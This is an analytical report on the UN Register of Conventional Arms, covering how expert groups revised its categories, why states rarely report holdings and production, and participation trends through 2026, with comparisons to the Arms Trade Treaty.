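The General Assembly set the first limits in the annex to its 1991 resolution. The 1992 panel lowered two of them before any state had reported, and later expert groups lowered two more. The last column below comes from the 2016 expert group's report (United Nations, 2016).

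| Category | 1991 resolution | 1992 panel | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Battle tanks | 16.5 tonnes, gun of 75 mm | same | same |
| II. Armoured combat vehicles | room for four infantrymen, or a gun of 20 mm | gun limit cut to 12.5 mm | same |
| III. Artillery | calibre of 100 mm | same | 75 mm |
| IV. Combat aircraft | no size limit | same | same, with armed drones named |
| V. Attack helicopters | no size limit | same | same |
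| VI. Warships | 850 tonnes | 750 tonnes, or less if armed with missiles or torpedoes of 25 km range | 500 tonnes, with the same exception |
| VII. Missiles and launchers | range of 25 km | same, without ground-to-air missiles | same, plus shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles |

The limits for tanks and artillery match those in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. They suited wars outside Europe less well, because a government could import any number of rifles, machine guns and light mortars and still truthfully file a nil return.

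The range limit for missiles also leaves gaps. The American Hellfire missile, which helicopters and drones fire at vehicles, flies roughly ten kilometres, too short a distance to be counted. A return can therefore list a country's new attack helicopters but omit the missiles they depend on.

### How an expert group works

The Assembly kept ordering reviews after the first in 1994, and by 2025 eleven groups of experts had met, usually three years apart. The Secretary-General appoints the members, who are mostly diplomats and defence officials. The 2016 group had members from 16 countries, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, and met for three separate weeks between April and July.

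Ebo's *GGE UNROCA opening session note* (2024) contains the opening remarks of Jimena Schiaffino, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the 2024–25 group. She described the first week as a kind of brainstorming session. In the second week the experts would discuss proposals that might become recommendations. After consulting their governments, they would agree on the final text in the third week. The group meets in private and decides by consensus. It can invite outside specialists to speak, but they must leave before the formal meeting resumes.

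The recommendations then go to the General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. As of 2016, no state had ever voted against a resolution on the Register. Agreement is harder to reach in the expert group, where one member can block a proposal that the others support. Wezeman and Wezeman, in *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, point out that the 2022 group included several states that report rarely or irregularly; these states could therefore block changes to a form they often did not fill in.

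Outsiders can seldom tell who blocked a proposed revision. The 2016 report sets out arguments on both sides at length, but it introduces them with phrases such as "the view was noted" and does not identify who made them.

### 1994 to 2000: three reviews and no new limits

The first three groups did not change any of the seven categories. They spent much of their time on two disputes unresolved since 1991, one about weapons of mass destruction and the other about whether to give holdings and national production the same status as transfers.

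The expert groups did agree on changes to reporting procedures. The 1994 group listed four events that a government might use to date a transfer: the equipment leaves the exporter's territory, it arrives in the importer's, title passes, or control passes. States could explain which one they used. The 1997 group moved the reporting deadline from 30 April to 31 May and recommended that the UN publish the information states volunteered about their holdings and national production. The 2000 group introduced a simpler form for nil returns and proposed regional workshops to attract more participants.

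The 2000 group also agreed that the Register covered only conventional arms, and that the Assembly should deal with weapons of mass destruction. This did nothing to satisfy Egypt, but it took the most divisive question off the experts' agenda, which probably made the next review easier.

### 2003 and 2006: lower limits and one exception

The 2003 group lowered the minimum calibre for artillery from 100 to 75 millimetres. This mainly added 81 and 82 millimetre mortars, which infantry can carry in pieces and which are common in civil wars.

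It also added shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. In November 2002 attackers in Mombasa, Kenya, had launched two of them at an Israeli airliner and narrowly missed. These missiles reach only about five kilometres, and category VII excluded ground-to-air missiles of any range. The experts kept that exclusion but admitted shoulder-fired missiles "on an exceptional basis". Because air defence is mainly defensive, making them an exception preserved the principle that the seven categories list weapons needed for an attack. It also kept out larger systems such as the Russian S-300.

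Governments report man-portable air-defence systems delivered as a complete set of missile and launcher, as well as launching mechanisms delivered alone, but they need not report missiles delivered without a launching mechanism. A country that already owns a hundred launchers could therefore import a thousand missiles without reporting any of them.

In 2006 the experts lowered the minimum displacement for warships from 750 to 500 tonnes. Smaller vessels with long-range missiles or torpedoes already counted, so the change mainly added patrol ships and corvettes armed with guns, which may be the largest ships in a small country's navy.

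Each cut to a reporting threshold also makes the Register's totals harder to compare over time. If a country's reported artillery imports rose between 2002 and 2004, the lower threshold might explain the whole increase.

The 2003 group described participation as relatively high and was willing to ask states for more. Fewer governments reported after 2008, and the experts' main concern became how to get the others reporting again. Wezeman and Wezeman judge that the groups have been generally unsuccessful in developing the Register since 2003. Few of the many ideas the groups discussed became recommendations, and the Assembly did not adopt all of those. That judgment is slightly unfair to their work on drones, but the groups have not lowered a size limit since 2006.

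### Small arms and the "plus one"

Expert groups have discussed small arms and light weapons since 2000. The 2003 group said states could report transfers of such weapons made for military use, and the 2006 group designed an optional form for doing so. The 2009 and 2013 groups asked the Secretary-General to find out whether governments were not reporting because small arms were not a full category. Between 2013 and 2015, only China, Germany, Jamaica, Lebanon, Qatar and the European Union sent their views.

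The 2016 experts disagreed about how to interpret this silence. Some thought they knew too little to change the Register and wanted to wait for the results of a new questionnaire. Others replied that the groups had discussed the subject for 16 years and that repeated consultations had already confirmed its importance.

Supporters of an eighth category argued that small arms do much of the damage in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, partly because legally traded guns leak into the illicit trade. Governments in those regions might report more often if the Register covered the weapons that worried them. Other reporting systems already included small arms. Supporters also argued that the Register exists to reveal dangerous accumulations of conventional arms of any type.

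Opponents made several arguments:

- Rifles would blur the Register's focus on weapons needed for an offensive.
- Other bodies use the seven categories as a reference, so changing them could have effects elsewhere.
- Some governments regard their small arms purchases as sensitive and might stop reporting altogether.
- Many small states would lose the easy option of a nil return. A country that buys no tanks or warships probably still buys rifles for its army, and its officials would have to collect the figures every year.

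The argument about nil returns was probably the strongest. More than half of the 113 returns in 2007 were nil, so a change that made nil returns harder to send could have led many participants to stop reporting. Supporters thought the Register's greater relevance would outweigh the extra work, but nobody had evidence either way.

The group compromised on the "seven-plus-one" formula, under which states could report small arms on a separate form for a trial period. The next group would decide whether to create an eighth category.

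An average of 30 states a year gave information on small arms in 2012–15, down from 44 in 2008–11 but still about half of the states that reported. The optional form did not seem to trouble governments that were already reporting, but these figures cannot show how a firmer request would have affected those that had stopped.

The trial arrangement became permanent, and there is still no eighth category. In its 2025 resolution the Assembly kept small arms optional, but UNODA tells governments on its website that they are "requested" to supply the data. UNODA has also addressed the problem of nil returns. According to its *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), the diplomatic note that opened that year's reporting round, a government can send a nil return for the seven categories alone or one that also covers small arms, so a country that imported only rifles can still send the first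 kind.

### Armed drones

The United States began firing missiles from Predator drones over Afghanistan in 2001. Expert groups discussed armed drones in 2006 and 2009 but made no recommendation. In 2013 they advised states to report them as combat aircraft or attack helicopters, and in 2016 they rewrote category IV as "Combat aircraft and unmanned combat aerial vehicles".

The old definition of combat aircraft did not mention a pilot, so governments could have reported armed drones under it from the start. The 2016 text removed the doubt by covering any uncrewed fixed-wing aircraft designed, equipped or modified to attack targets, with no minimum size or range. Unarmed drones remain outside, even if they find targets for artillery. Even the change's sponsors seem to have been confused about where it belongs, since the Secretary-General's foreword and the chair's covering letter both assign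 it to category V instead of category IV.

The 2016 group considered a similar change for armed drones with rotors but put it off because it had seen little evidence that countries were trading them and the technology was still developing. In the meantime, it encouraged states to identify any such drones in the comments column. The 2022 group added them to category V. Wezeman and Wezeman call that group's changes to the categories only marginal.

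A register of trade can reasonably wait for evidence of trade before it adds a weapon, but it will then always lag behind the market. By 2022, soldiers in Ukraine were dropping grenades from converted civilian quadcopters. These usually lack the integrated system for aiming and controlling fire that the definition proposed in 2016 required.

The table compares the year each weapon came into wide use with the year an expert group added it to the Register. The dates of wide use are approximate.

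| Weapon | In wide use from about | Covered from |
|---|---|---|
| Mortars of 81 and 82 mm | 1930s | 2003 |
| Shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles | early 1970s | 2003 |
| Warships of 500 to 749 tonnes | before 1945 | 2006 |
| Small arms and light weapons | long before 1991 | 2003 as optional background; 2016 as the "plus one" |
| Armed fixed-wing drones | 2001 in the United States; about 2015 elsewhere | 2013 by advice to states; 2016 by definition |
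| Armed rotary-wing drones | about 2020 | 2022 |

The longest delays concerned mortars and small arms, which governments knew about in 1991 and chose to leave out. Drones are the better test of how quickly the Register can adapt to new technology. The new definition of category IV came ten years after the first discussion of drones.

### The proposals that keep coming back

The 2016 group had proposals for all seven categories but adopted only the one on fixed-wing drones and passed the rest to the next group. These included lowering the artillery limit to 50 or 35 millimetres and the warship limit to 150 tonnes, dropping the weight limit for tanks, shortening or removing the minimum range for missiles, and adding ground-to-air missiles.

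Several proposals concerned equipment that makes an army or air force more effective without itself attacking, such as refuelling aircraft, tank transporters, bridge-laying vehicles and troop-carrying helicopters. There is a good case for including this equipment, because an air force that buys four refuelling aircraft may gain more reach than one that buys a dozen extra fighters, but only the fighters appear in the Register. It is hard to decide where to stop, though, since the same reasoning could extend to transport planes and eventually to lorries.

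Deferring a proposal to the next group suits a body that works by consensus, because supporters can say the proposal is still under consideration and opponents get a three-year delay. The next group has different members, who may have to go through the arguments again.

### The 2025 change and Russia's objection

The 2024–25 group held its sessions in December, February and May. In the first week, its members heard from a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research about uncrewed boats and submarines, and from the head of Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons found in war zones, about ammunition. The war in Ukraine had made both subjects pressing. From 2022, the Ukrainians attacked Russian warships with uncrewed boats weighing about a tonne, far below the Register's 500-tonne threshold. Both armies fired thousands of shells a day, and the Register covers guns but not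 shells. Schiaffino also mentioned the military use of artificial intelligence as a challenge for the Register.

The group's report went to the Assembly as document A/80/121. On 24 October 2025, before the Assembly acted on it, the Russian delegate told the First Committee that the Register was a key mechanism for transparency, according to an automatic transcript (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting*, 2025). But he was sceptical about attempts by "certain countries" to widen its scope, because states had used it for purposes outside that scope, including to set the terms of arms embargoes.

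When the Security Council restricted arms sales to North Korea in 2006 and to Iran in 2010, it used the Register's seven categories to define the major weapons it was banning. The 2016 group counted only two such cases. Russia had a contract to sell Iran S-300 air-defence missiles, but the Register's definition left out ground-to-air missiles, so the embargo did not clearly forbid the sale. President Medvedev banned the sale by decree, and President Putin lifted that ban in 2015. If the Register had included ground-to-air missiles in 2010, the same embargo wording would have covered the S-300.

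Russia therefore has a point that a definition diplomats write for a voluntary report can end up in a binding prohibition. A government that expects this will resist wider definitions. But Russia can veto any embargo, and, as some of the 2016 experts pointed out, the Security Council can choose which categories to use. The argument is stronger for a country that could face an embargo and has no veto.

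On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/28, deciding "to adapt the scope of the Register in conformity with the recommendations" of the 2025 report. That paragraph of the resolution does not describe the changes. In February 2026 UNODA quoted it in a note to governments and asked for returns on major arms and small arms, but did not explain what was different. In March its public list still had the seven headings that followed the 2022 review, so officials could not learn from the note or the list how the scope had changed.

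On the usual cycle, the next group would meet in 2027 and 2028, and the Assembly would act on its report at the end of 2028. States would first apply any new wording in the returns due in May 2029. A weapon that entered the market in early 2026 and fell outside the current definitions would go unreported for about three years. A chip register with the same timetable could miss a generation of hardware if its limits were badly set.

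## Holdings and national production: why states rarely report them

The optional part of the Register covers holdings and national production. UNODA publishes whatever governments send for it, but few of them send anything.

In 1991 the General Assembly called on all states to report their arms trade but only invited them to add figures on holdings and national production. By 2019 it was addressing the invitation to states "in a position to do so", which lets a government decline without giving a reason. The invitation still stood "pending further development of the Register". Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and Wezeman (2020), in *Transparency in Arms Procurement*, a SIPRI study, took this to mean that the Assembly intended to turn the invitation into a request eventually. In the 2025 resolution, as UNODA quotes it, the Assembly uses a stronger verb and "calls upon" such states to report, but it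 adds the word "voluntarily". The quoted paragraph no longer mentions further development.

### Two neighbours and a hundred tanks

Suppose that two neighbours each add 100 tanks to their armies in the same year. One imports them. Both the importer and the seller can report the transfer, so the purchase can become public even if the importer sends no return. The other country buys its tanks from a domestic factory and, if it traded no major weapons that year, can truthfully send a nil return. Anyone who looked only at the trade figures would think that only the importer was arming, and the importer would have to guess what its neighbour had bought.

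Holdings matter too, because the effect of a transfer depends on what the country already had. Importing 100 tanks triples the tank force of a country that had 50 but adds a tenth to that of a country that had 1,000.

Full reporting would also let readers check the figures. A country's holdings at the end of a year should equal its holdings at the start, plus imports and domestic purchases, minus exports and weapons scrapped or lost. If a country with 900 tanks imports 100, builds none and exports 20, it should report no more than 980 a year later. Of the 43 states that sent returns for 2018, only seven gave all the figures needed for this calculation. Mirror comparison cannot replace this check, because no other government reports the tanks that a country builds for itself.

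Many weapons are partly imported and partly produced at home. Under a licence, a foreign company sells a country the design and some of the parts, and a local factory builds or assembles the weapon. Wezeman and colleagues estimate that India acquired about 252 Su-30MKI fighters from Russia between 2002 and 2018. India reported importing 72 of them, and Russia reported exporting 52. Indian factories assembled or partly built most of the 252, which probably explains why so many went unreported. But the Register's rules count a complete weapon in kit form as a transfer, so some of the unreported aircraft arguably belonged in both countries' returns.

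Pakistan has also moved from importing finished weapons to building them under licence, which has made its suppliers' returns less informative. Between 2011 and 2017 the United Arab Emirates assembled six corvettes with components from several European countries, and no return to the Register mentions them. According to UNIDIR's *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), many states are turning to such arrangements. The Register will therefore miss more weapons even if every government keeps reporting as it does now. A chip register limited to transfers would similarly miss chips made and used in one country.

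### What the expert groups proposed

Every expert group since 1994 has considered giving national production the same status as trade, and none has recommended it. In 2016 the experts agreed that the Register did not cover every way a state could build up a dangerous stock of weapons. They examined a proposal to request production figures from all states, but recommended that the Secretary-General "continue to invite" such figures. The 2019 group discussed the question again and could not agree on any change.

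The 2016 United Nations report gives one reason for caution about holdings, that they involve "security sensitivities" for some states. On national production, it makes the case for equal treatment and records no argument against it, though there presumably was one.

Holdings are sensitive because a full inventory shows what an army lacks, whereas a delivery shows only what it has gained. A government that declares 12 combat aircraft tells its neighbour how few an attack would have to destroy. A strong state may be willing to publish its numbers to deter an attack, but a weak one has more to lose. Two rivals each have little reason to report first unless they expect the other to follow. India and Pakistan both reported their imports for most years up to 2015, but by 2020 neither had ever reported holdings or national production.

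UNODA's list of the 20 states with experts in the 2022 group includes China, India and Russia, and an Indian diplomat, Muanpuii Saiawi, chaired the group. None of the three states was reporting holdings or national production when SIPRI examined their returns two years earlier. Any of them could have blocked a change because the group worked by consensus, but this doesn't prove that any did.

The 2022 group agreed on two reference forms, one for national production and one for holdings, according to United Nations records of that autumn's First Committee debate. Until then, states had sent production figures in various formats, although the 2016 experts had pointed out that the online reporting tool already contained what amounted to a form. UNIDIR describes the new production form as the only change any group has recommended on production reporting. The form may save officials some time,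 but it does not give governments a new reason to report.

### How many states report

By 2016, 54 states had reported their holdings at least once since the Register began, and 48 had reported national production. Far fewer did so in any one year. The counts for 2012 to 2015 in the table are calculated from percentages in the 2016 report, and those for 2019 come from SIPRI's study.

| Year of return | States that sent a return | Included holdings | Included national production |
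|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 52 | 20 | 10 |
| 2013 | 69 | 25 | 11 |
| 2014 | 59 | 22 | 10 |
| 2015 | 54 | 25 | 10 |
| 2019 | 43 | 18 | 9 |

The number of states reporting national production had already fallen sharply before the first of these years, from an average of 21 a year in 2008–11. It fell again in 2022, when only four of the 40 states that had sent returns by the end of August included production data. The new forms cannot have affected that figure, because the expert group's report is dated 30 June, a month after the returns were due.

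The total number of returns has since recovered, to 71 in 2024 and 75 in 2025. UNODA's note to governments does not give the number that covered holdings or production, so it is unclear whether reporting on these optional categories also recovered.

Some reports contain little detail. Of the 18 states that gave their holdings for 2018, only 12 described the weapons. The others gave a total for each category, and a total for combat aircraft can include both new fighters and ones that are barely airworthy. The United States reported buying eight warships from its own shipyards in 2017 without naming them. US government sources show that they ranged from a 100,000-tonne aircraft carrier to a lightly armed 260-tonne patrol vessel, which would normally be too small for the Register to count.

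### What governments publish at home

SIPRI's study compared what governments tell the UN with what they publish themselves. It looked at 14 countries that were involved in military confrontations or lay in regions where new weapons could easily raise tension. Only Germany and Japan had sent full figures every year both to the Register (trade, holdings and national production) and to the UN's separate report on military spending, which is also voluntary, though Japan leaves out its missiles for "reasons of national security". The United States had also reported all three kinds of figures to the Register from the start, but stopped reporting its spending to the UN after 2015.

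The table shows eight of the other twelve as they stood in 2020.

| Country | Holdings and production in its returns | What it publishes at home |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Both, as totals per category | Exact numbers of major weapons for which it requests funding |
| France | Both, usually in detail, but some years are missing | Most of what its returns leave out, for example in Senate budget documents |
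| India | Neither | Fairly detailed figures, spread over various documents |
| Russia | Neither | Usually a yearly overview of deliveries, sometimes by type |
| Pakistan | Neither | Details of the production of selected major weapons |
| China | Neither | No regular, comprehensive documents |
| Iran | No return since the one for 1998 | No detailed figures for holdings or production |
| Saudi Arabia | No returns | Total military spending only |

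Similarly, far more states release figures for their military spending than report it to the UN. Wezeman and colleagues looked for the military spending of 169 states in 2019 and found government documents with figures for 147 of them. For 138, the documents also had a breakdown that could give some idea of spending on weapons. Only 30 states had reported their 2018 spending to the UN.

SIPRI concluded that many governments already have the information and could easily report it. That is fair for France and the United States, but less certain for countries whose budgets only have lines such as "capital" or "development", which may include buildings and don't show how many tanks the money bought. Even the American figures are for weapons the government has requested money to buy, so an official would still have to work out which ones had arrived.

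The study saw little chance that the Register would become comprehensive. It suggested that an independent institution collect governments' own documents and other verifiable sources in a public database. UNIDIR prefers reporting between states, arguing that only public reporting by governments can provide genuine trust. The two proposals overlap, because much of the database would consist of figures that governments had published themselves. The database would not work for China or Iran, which publish too little to collect.

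### Secrecy, low status and lack of staff

Military secrecy is a good explanation for China and Iran, which also withhold these figures from their own citizens. It doesn't explain India's omissions, because India publishes details of the same purchases in government documents. A government might not want all its figures in one official table, where a rival can easily find them, but no source shows that this is India's reason.

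Russia's case suggests that a state's willingness to report depends on who will see the figures. Russia belongs to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, whose 57 participating states have agreed to exchange confidential reports every year on part of their holdings and their purchases of major weapons. Russia therefore agreed to share with dozens of governments, including NATO members, information that it has never given the UN, where anyone could read it.

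About twice as many states reported their holdings as reported their production, partly because most countries have no industry that can build tanks or warships and so have no production to declare. This suggests that secrecy is not the main obstacle everywhere, since an inventory reveals more than a year's purchases.

The lower formal status of the information probably matters less than its critics assume. Between 2012 and 2015, small arms, holdings and national production were all optional background information, yet an average of 30 states a year reported small arms, 23 reported holdings and 10 reported production. Something other than status must explain these differences.

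The Inter-American Convention on Transparency in Conventional Weapons Acquisitions, in force since 2002, offers a better test. It legally requires its parties to notify one another of the major weapons they acquire, whether they import them or build them at home. The expert groups have never agreed to treat the two equally. Seventeen of the 35 members of the Organization of American States had joined by 2020, but SIPRI found no public record that any of them had reported an acquisition since 2015.

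SIPRI nevertheless hoped that more emphasis on national production would answer the complaint that the Register discriminates against importers, and so bring some states back. Holtom and colleagues doubt that it would increase participation much, though they favour the change because it would give a fuller picture of how states arm themselves. Their doubt is easier to support, because governments also stopped sending trade figures, which have had higher status since 1991. A request for production data would also remain voluntary, so China, India and Russia could ignore it.

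Some states send no return because they lack staff. The 2022 expert group found that many governments had nobody assigned to compile the data, and that some saw little connection between the Register and their own security concerns, such as terrorism or organised crime. Lack of staff is a weak explanation for missing production figures, because a country that can build warships usually has enough officials to report them, and most large producers already have someone who completes the return.

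The big producers also face less pressure to declare what they build than what they sell. Holtom and colleagues note that many of the largest exporters report their sales because national laws or regulations require it. If a government hides an export, the buyer's return may still list it, but no other country's return will list the tanks a government built for its own army.

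## Participation from 2001 to 2026: the fall, the partial recovery and the US withdrawal

Governments also cut back on reporting exports and imports, the part of the Register that the General Assembly requests from every state. A record 124 states sent a report for transfers made in 2001, but only about 40 did for 2020. The number recovered to 75 in 2025, but in January 2026 the United States, the world's largest arms exporter, ordered its officials to stop taking part.

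### Why the totals differ

Several totals have been published for most of the recent years, and they can differ widely. Governments were due to report their 2021 transfers by 31 May 2022. The UN's printed report that July covered 37 states, according to Holtom and colleagues. UNIDIR found 40 returns at the end of August. By the end of 2023 Wezeman and Wezeman had counted 56. Nijs (2026), in *Status of Reporting*, gives 65 as of August 2026, with 62 in the UN's online database and, apparently, three more elsewhere on UNODA's website. Nijs works for the secretariat of the Arms Trade Treaty, a separate agreement whose parties must report their arms trade every year.

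Late returns probably explain most of this growth. The United States missed the 2022 deadline because of staffing problems and sent its figures for 2021 and 2022 together in 2023. UNIDIR reasonably warned in September 2022 that reporting might be the lowest in the Register's history, but 2021 is no longer the year with the lowest reporting.

Writers also date returns differently. A return on 2020 transfers arrives in 2021, and some sources list it under 2020, others under 2021. UNODA counts a state that sends a rolling nil return as taking part for three years, but Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar (2020), in *Reporting on Conventional Arms Transfers and Transfer Controls*, could not find out which states had sent one. They looked for returns in the Secretary-General's annual reports, an old database that closed to the public in mid-2019 and its replacement. Some returns appeared in only one of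 these places, and some that had been in the old database were missing from the new one.

Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar put the number of returns at 83 to 98 a year in the 1990s, 113 to 123 a year for 2002–2006 and 61 for 2013. The table shows the lowest and highest totals published for each year since 2017.

| Transfers made in | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 52 | 60 |
| 2018 | 36 | 43 |
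| 2019 | 40 | no other total |
| 2020 | 39 | 41 |
| 2021 | 37 | 65 |
| 2022 | 70 | 79 |
| 2023 | 65 | 72 |
| 2024 | 75 | 76 |
| 2025 | 72 (by 23 August 2026) | no other total |

Most of the figures up to 2020 come from SIPRI's researchers, and the highest totals since then come from Nijs. For 2017, Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar found 52 returns online, while UNODA reported 60. Two years later, Wezeman and Wezeman, also writing for SIPRI, said the number had not exceeded 48 since 2014, which contradicts both figures. For the returns it received in 2024, UNODA gave a total of 65 in its disarmament yearbook and 71 in its February 2026 note to governments.

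The totals show the same general trend. Participation fell from well over 100 states in the mid-2000s to around 40 for 2018–2020, then recovered to between 65 and 79, which is still below 1990s levels.

### The loss of nil returns

Most of the states that stopped reporting had nothing to declare. In 2000–2003, an average of 59 per cent of returns were nil returns, according to Holtom and colleagues, but for 2020 only 10 per cent were. Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar give the shares for three years in between. Multiplying each share by the number of returns gives a rough count of nil and other returns.

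| Year | Returns | Nil share | Nil returns | Returns with data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 124 | 59% | 73 | 51 |
| 2007 | 113 | 53% | 60 | 53 |
| 2014 | 59 | 23% | 14 | 45 |
| 2018 | 36 | 14% | 5 | 31 |
| 2020 | 39 | 10% | 4 | 35 |

The 2001 row uses the average share for 2000–2003, and the rows for 2007 and 2014 may be off by a year because the sources date returns differently. Between 2001 and 2020, the number of returns to the Register fell by 85. Nil returns accounted for about 69 of that drop, or four-fifths.

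The pattern behind the four-fifths figure changed partway through the period. Up to 2007, the number of returns with data did not fall. Between 2007 and 2014, the total number of returns fell by 54, and nil returns accounted for about 46 of that drop. Between 2014 and 2018, the total fell by another 23, of which only about nine were nil returns and 14 were returns with data.

Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar saw the same change. Until the mid-2010s, they write, governments were losing interest in the Register, but it did not necessarily contain less information. After that, they could no longer find returns from some significant traders, including China and the United States for 2018, France for 2016 and 2018, and Pakistan for 2016 to 2018. They suspected that some of these governments had reported but UNODA had not put the returns online. They could not check this, but they were probably right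 about China and the United States, because Wezeman and Wezeman later wrote that both had reported every year in the decade before 2021. The fall in returns with data was therefore smaller than the table suggests.

When a government stops filing nil returns, little information about weapons is lost, but there is again doubt about whether it had any transfers to declare, which nil returns were meant to remove. Governments with nothing to declare also have the least reason to keep reporting, since they get the same paperwork every spring and nobody reacts to what they file.

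### Testing the explanations

The 2022 expert group attributed low participation to a lack of staff, the Register's weak connection to many states' security concerns, the growing number of other reports that governments have to write, and the UN secretariat's limited capacity to encourage reporting.

A lack of staff should affect poor countries most, and low-income states did report very little. Their reporting rate peaked at 10 per cent, for 2015, and in three of the six years from 2013 to 2018 none of them sent a return. But they had so few returns to lose that they cannot explain the fall in those years. By Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar's count, the number of European states reporting dropped from 41 to 24, about two-thirds of the worldwide fall. The number of high-income states reporting dropped from 40 to 22. Some of the missing returns may exist but not be online, but a shortage of trained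 officials in Africa or the Caribbean does not explain why they are missing.

Many of these governments already had the figures and had published them elsewhere. In 2021, 45 of the 57 OSCE states reported their 2020 transfers to that organisation, using the Register's own categories and format, and the OSCE put the reports online. Wezeman and Wezeman found that 16 of the 45 did not send equivalent returns to the UN. Of the 52 governments that published Arms Trade Treaty reports for 2020, 18, including Italy, did not report to the Register. Secrecy and the work of collecting data cannot explain why a government would publish its figures but not send them to the UN. It is more likely that a different official handled the UN request, or that nobody thought it mattered.

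Evidence from other reporting schemes supports the idea of reporting fatigue. Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar list 12 international and regional schemes that ask governments to report their arms transfers or their controls on them. For each year from 2016 to 2018, 74 or 75 states reported to at least one of the Register, the Arms Trade Treaty and the OSCE, while the number reporting to the Register fell. Governments were still publishing data on their arms trade, but few completed every report they were supposed to send.

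The Arms Trade Treaty is the most obvious rival to the Register, and SIPRI in 2019 described participation in the Register as suffering from "competition" from a similar reporting instrument. The treaty came into force in December 2014, and its first annual reports were due in May 2016. By then, returns to the Register had already fallen from 113 in 2007 to 54 in 2015, so the treaty can explain only some of the later losses. Holtom and colleagues point out that African and Latin American governments were sending treaty reports in 2022 while neglecting the Register, and they attribute this largely to the treaty's full coverage of small arms.

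Their argument about small arms fits the record of another UN scheme, the 2001 Programme of Action, under which governments report on their efforts to stop the illicit trade in small arms. In 2018 a record 120 states reported, and the share of low-income states doing so had risen to 53 per cent, from 30 per cent in 2014. Most of the same governments had sent the Register nothing. They evidently had the staff to report on a subject that concerned them, so for the poorest states, a lack of relevance looks like a better explanation than a lack of staff for not reporting to the Register. Relevance explains less well what happened in Europe, where returns fell in the years after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, even though tanks and missiles were becoming more relevant.

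Reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, has grown. Its parties have agreed to exchange yearly declarations as a confidence-building measure, and like the Register the convention has no inspectors. The United Nations' *Championing disarmament* reports that a record 113 parties sent declarations in 2024, up from 105 in 2023 and 17 in 1987. If governments were simply tired of reporting, these numbers should have fallen too. But reporting is easier under the convention, because a declaration becomes public only if the government consents, as UNODA's *CBM statistics* (2024) explains, and because the request comes from the treaty's own members instead of the General Assembly. Even so, roughly two-fifths of the parties did not report in 2024.

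Of the possible explanations, only the capacity of the UN secretariat has been tested by something close to an experiment. In 2023 UNODA made special efforts to encourage reporting, both to the Register and to the UN's separate report on military spending. Wezeman and Wezeman found that Register returns rose from 56 or 57 (they give both numbers) to 70, mainly because ten more states in the Americas took part. Reports on military spending reached 62, up from between 30 and 46 a year over the previous five years. The following year, by UNODA's count, the totals fell to 65 and 57. Outreach seems to work, but UNODA may have to repeat it every year.

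### Reports that only other parties can read

The Arms Trade Treaty makes reporting a legal duty, so its record shows what a binding rule would add. Each party must report its exports and imports for the previous year by 31 May, the same deadline as the Register's. The Stimson Center (2025) counted 116 parties in 2025, 113 of them with a report due. By August 2026 there were 118 parties, 115 reports were due and 70 had arrived.

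Nijs gives two rates for each year: the share of reports that had arrived by the first conference of parties after the deadline, and the share that has arrived to date. The first rate was 72 per cent for 2015 and has stayed between 54 and 64 per cent since 2017, with 61 per cent for 2025. Late reports add ten points or more over several years. The second rate falls from 87 per cent for 2015 to 69 per cent for 2024, partly because governments have had less time to send late reports for recent years. The treaty's record is better described as an early drop followed by a plateau. More than a third of the governments with a legal duty to report miss the first conference, and between a fifth and a third have still not reported years later. Nijs does not mention any penalty.

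Reports under the treaty are also less public than those to the Register. The secretariat must distribute them to the parties but need not publish them. A government can leave out commercially sensitive or national security information, or restrict its whole report to the other parties. The share of reports closed to the public rose from 8 per cent for 2015 to 35 per cent for 2020, and was 30 per cent for 2025.

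More than a hundred governments can still read a closed report. But India, Russia and the United States cannot, because they have not joined the treaty. Parliaments, journalists and SIPRI cannot read it either. A closed report therefore does not help a government reassure a neighbour outside the treaty.

Supporters of closed reporting could argue that some states would otherwise not report at all. The figures don't settle this. The share of closed reports more than quadrupled between 2015 and 2020 while the overall reporting rate did not rise, but the rate might have fallen further without the option. A chip register would face the question of closed reports from the start, because it would involve companies' secrets as well as governments'.

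The Register, where reporting is voluntary for 193 states, now receives more public reports than the treaty, which requires reports from 115. In August 2022 UNIDIR found 41 public treaty reports and 40 Register returns for 2021. For 2025, about 49 of the 70 treaty reports are public, compared with 72 Register returns.

### The recovery and the tick-box

By Nijs's totals, Register returns rose from about 40 for 2020 to at least 65 for every later year. Outreach accounts for some of the rise. The 2022 expert group also recommended that interested governments form an "informal group of friends" of the Register to raise participation, but it is unclear how much such a group has done.

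The other change was a tick-box that the parties to the Arms Trade Treaty added to their reporting form in 2021. It asks whether UNODA may use the report as the basis for a return to the Register, so a government that ticks it satisfies both schemes with one document. UNIDIR counted 18 governments that ticked the box in 2022, the first year it was in use. Holtom and colleagues worked out that 11 of them were already in the Register's figures, so the tick-box added about seven returns.

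Use of the tick-box has grown since. By August 2026, governments had allowed 31 of the 80 reports on 2021 to be sent to the UN, and 41 reports for each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. If the same share as in 2022 would not otherwise have reported, the tick-box now adds about 16 returns a year. Without them, the total for 2025 would be about 56, which is above the low point but less than half the 2001 total. This estimate is rough because some governments may have stopped filing separately once the tick-box made it unnecessary, in which case its contribution would be larger.

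The tick-box did more to increase participation than online reporting did. Having to send a form twice seems to have been more of an obstacle for governments than filling it in. The UN introduced online reporting to the Register in May 2012. Returns rose the following year but by 2015 were almost back to their 2012 level. The treaty secretariat also has an online tool, but the share of reports that governments submit through it has fallen from 18 per cent for 2018 to 8 per cent for 2025.

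This shortcut could make the Register's data inconsistent. The treaty lets governments report either the exports they authorised or the exports that took place, while the Register covers only deliveries. Unless UNODA separates them out, a government that reports authorisations and ticks the box could pass on licences for weapons that have not been delivered and may never be. The importer's return would then not match, and nobody reading the database could see why. A chip register could have the same problem, since export licences and customs records both exist and count different things.

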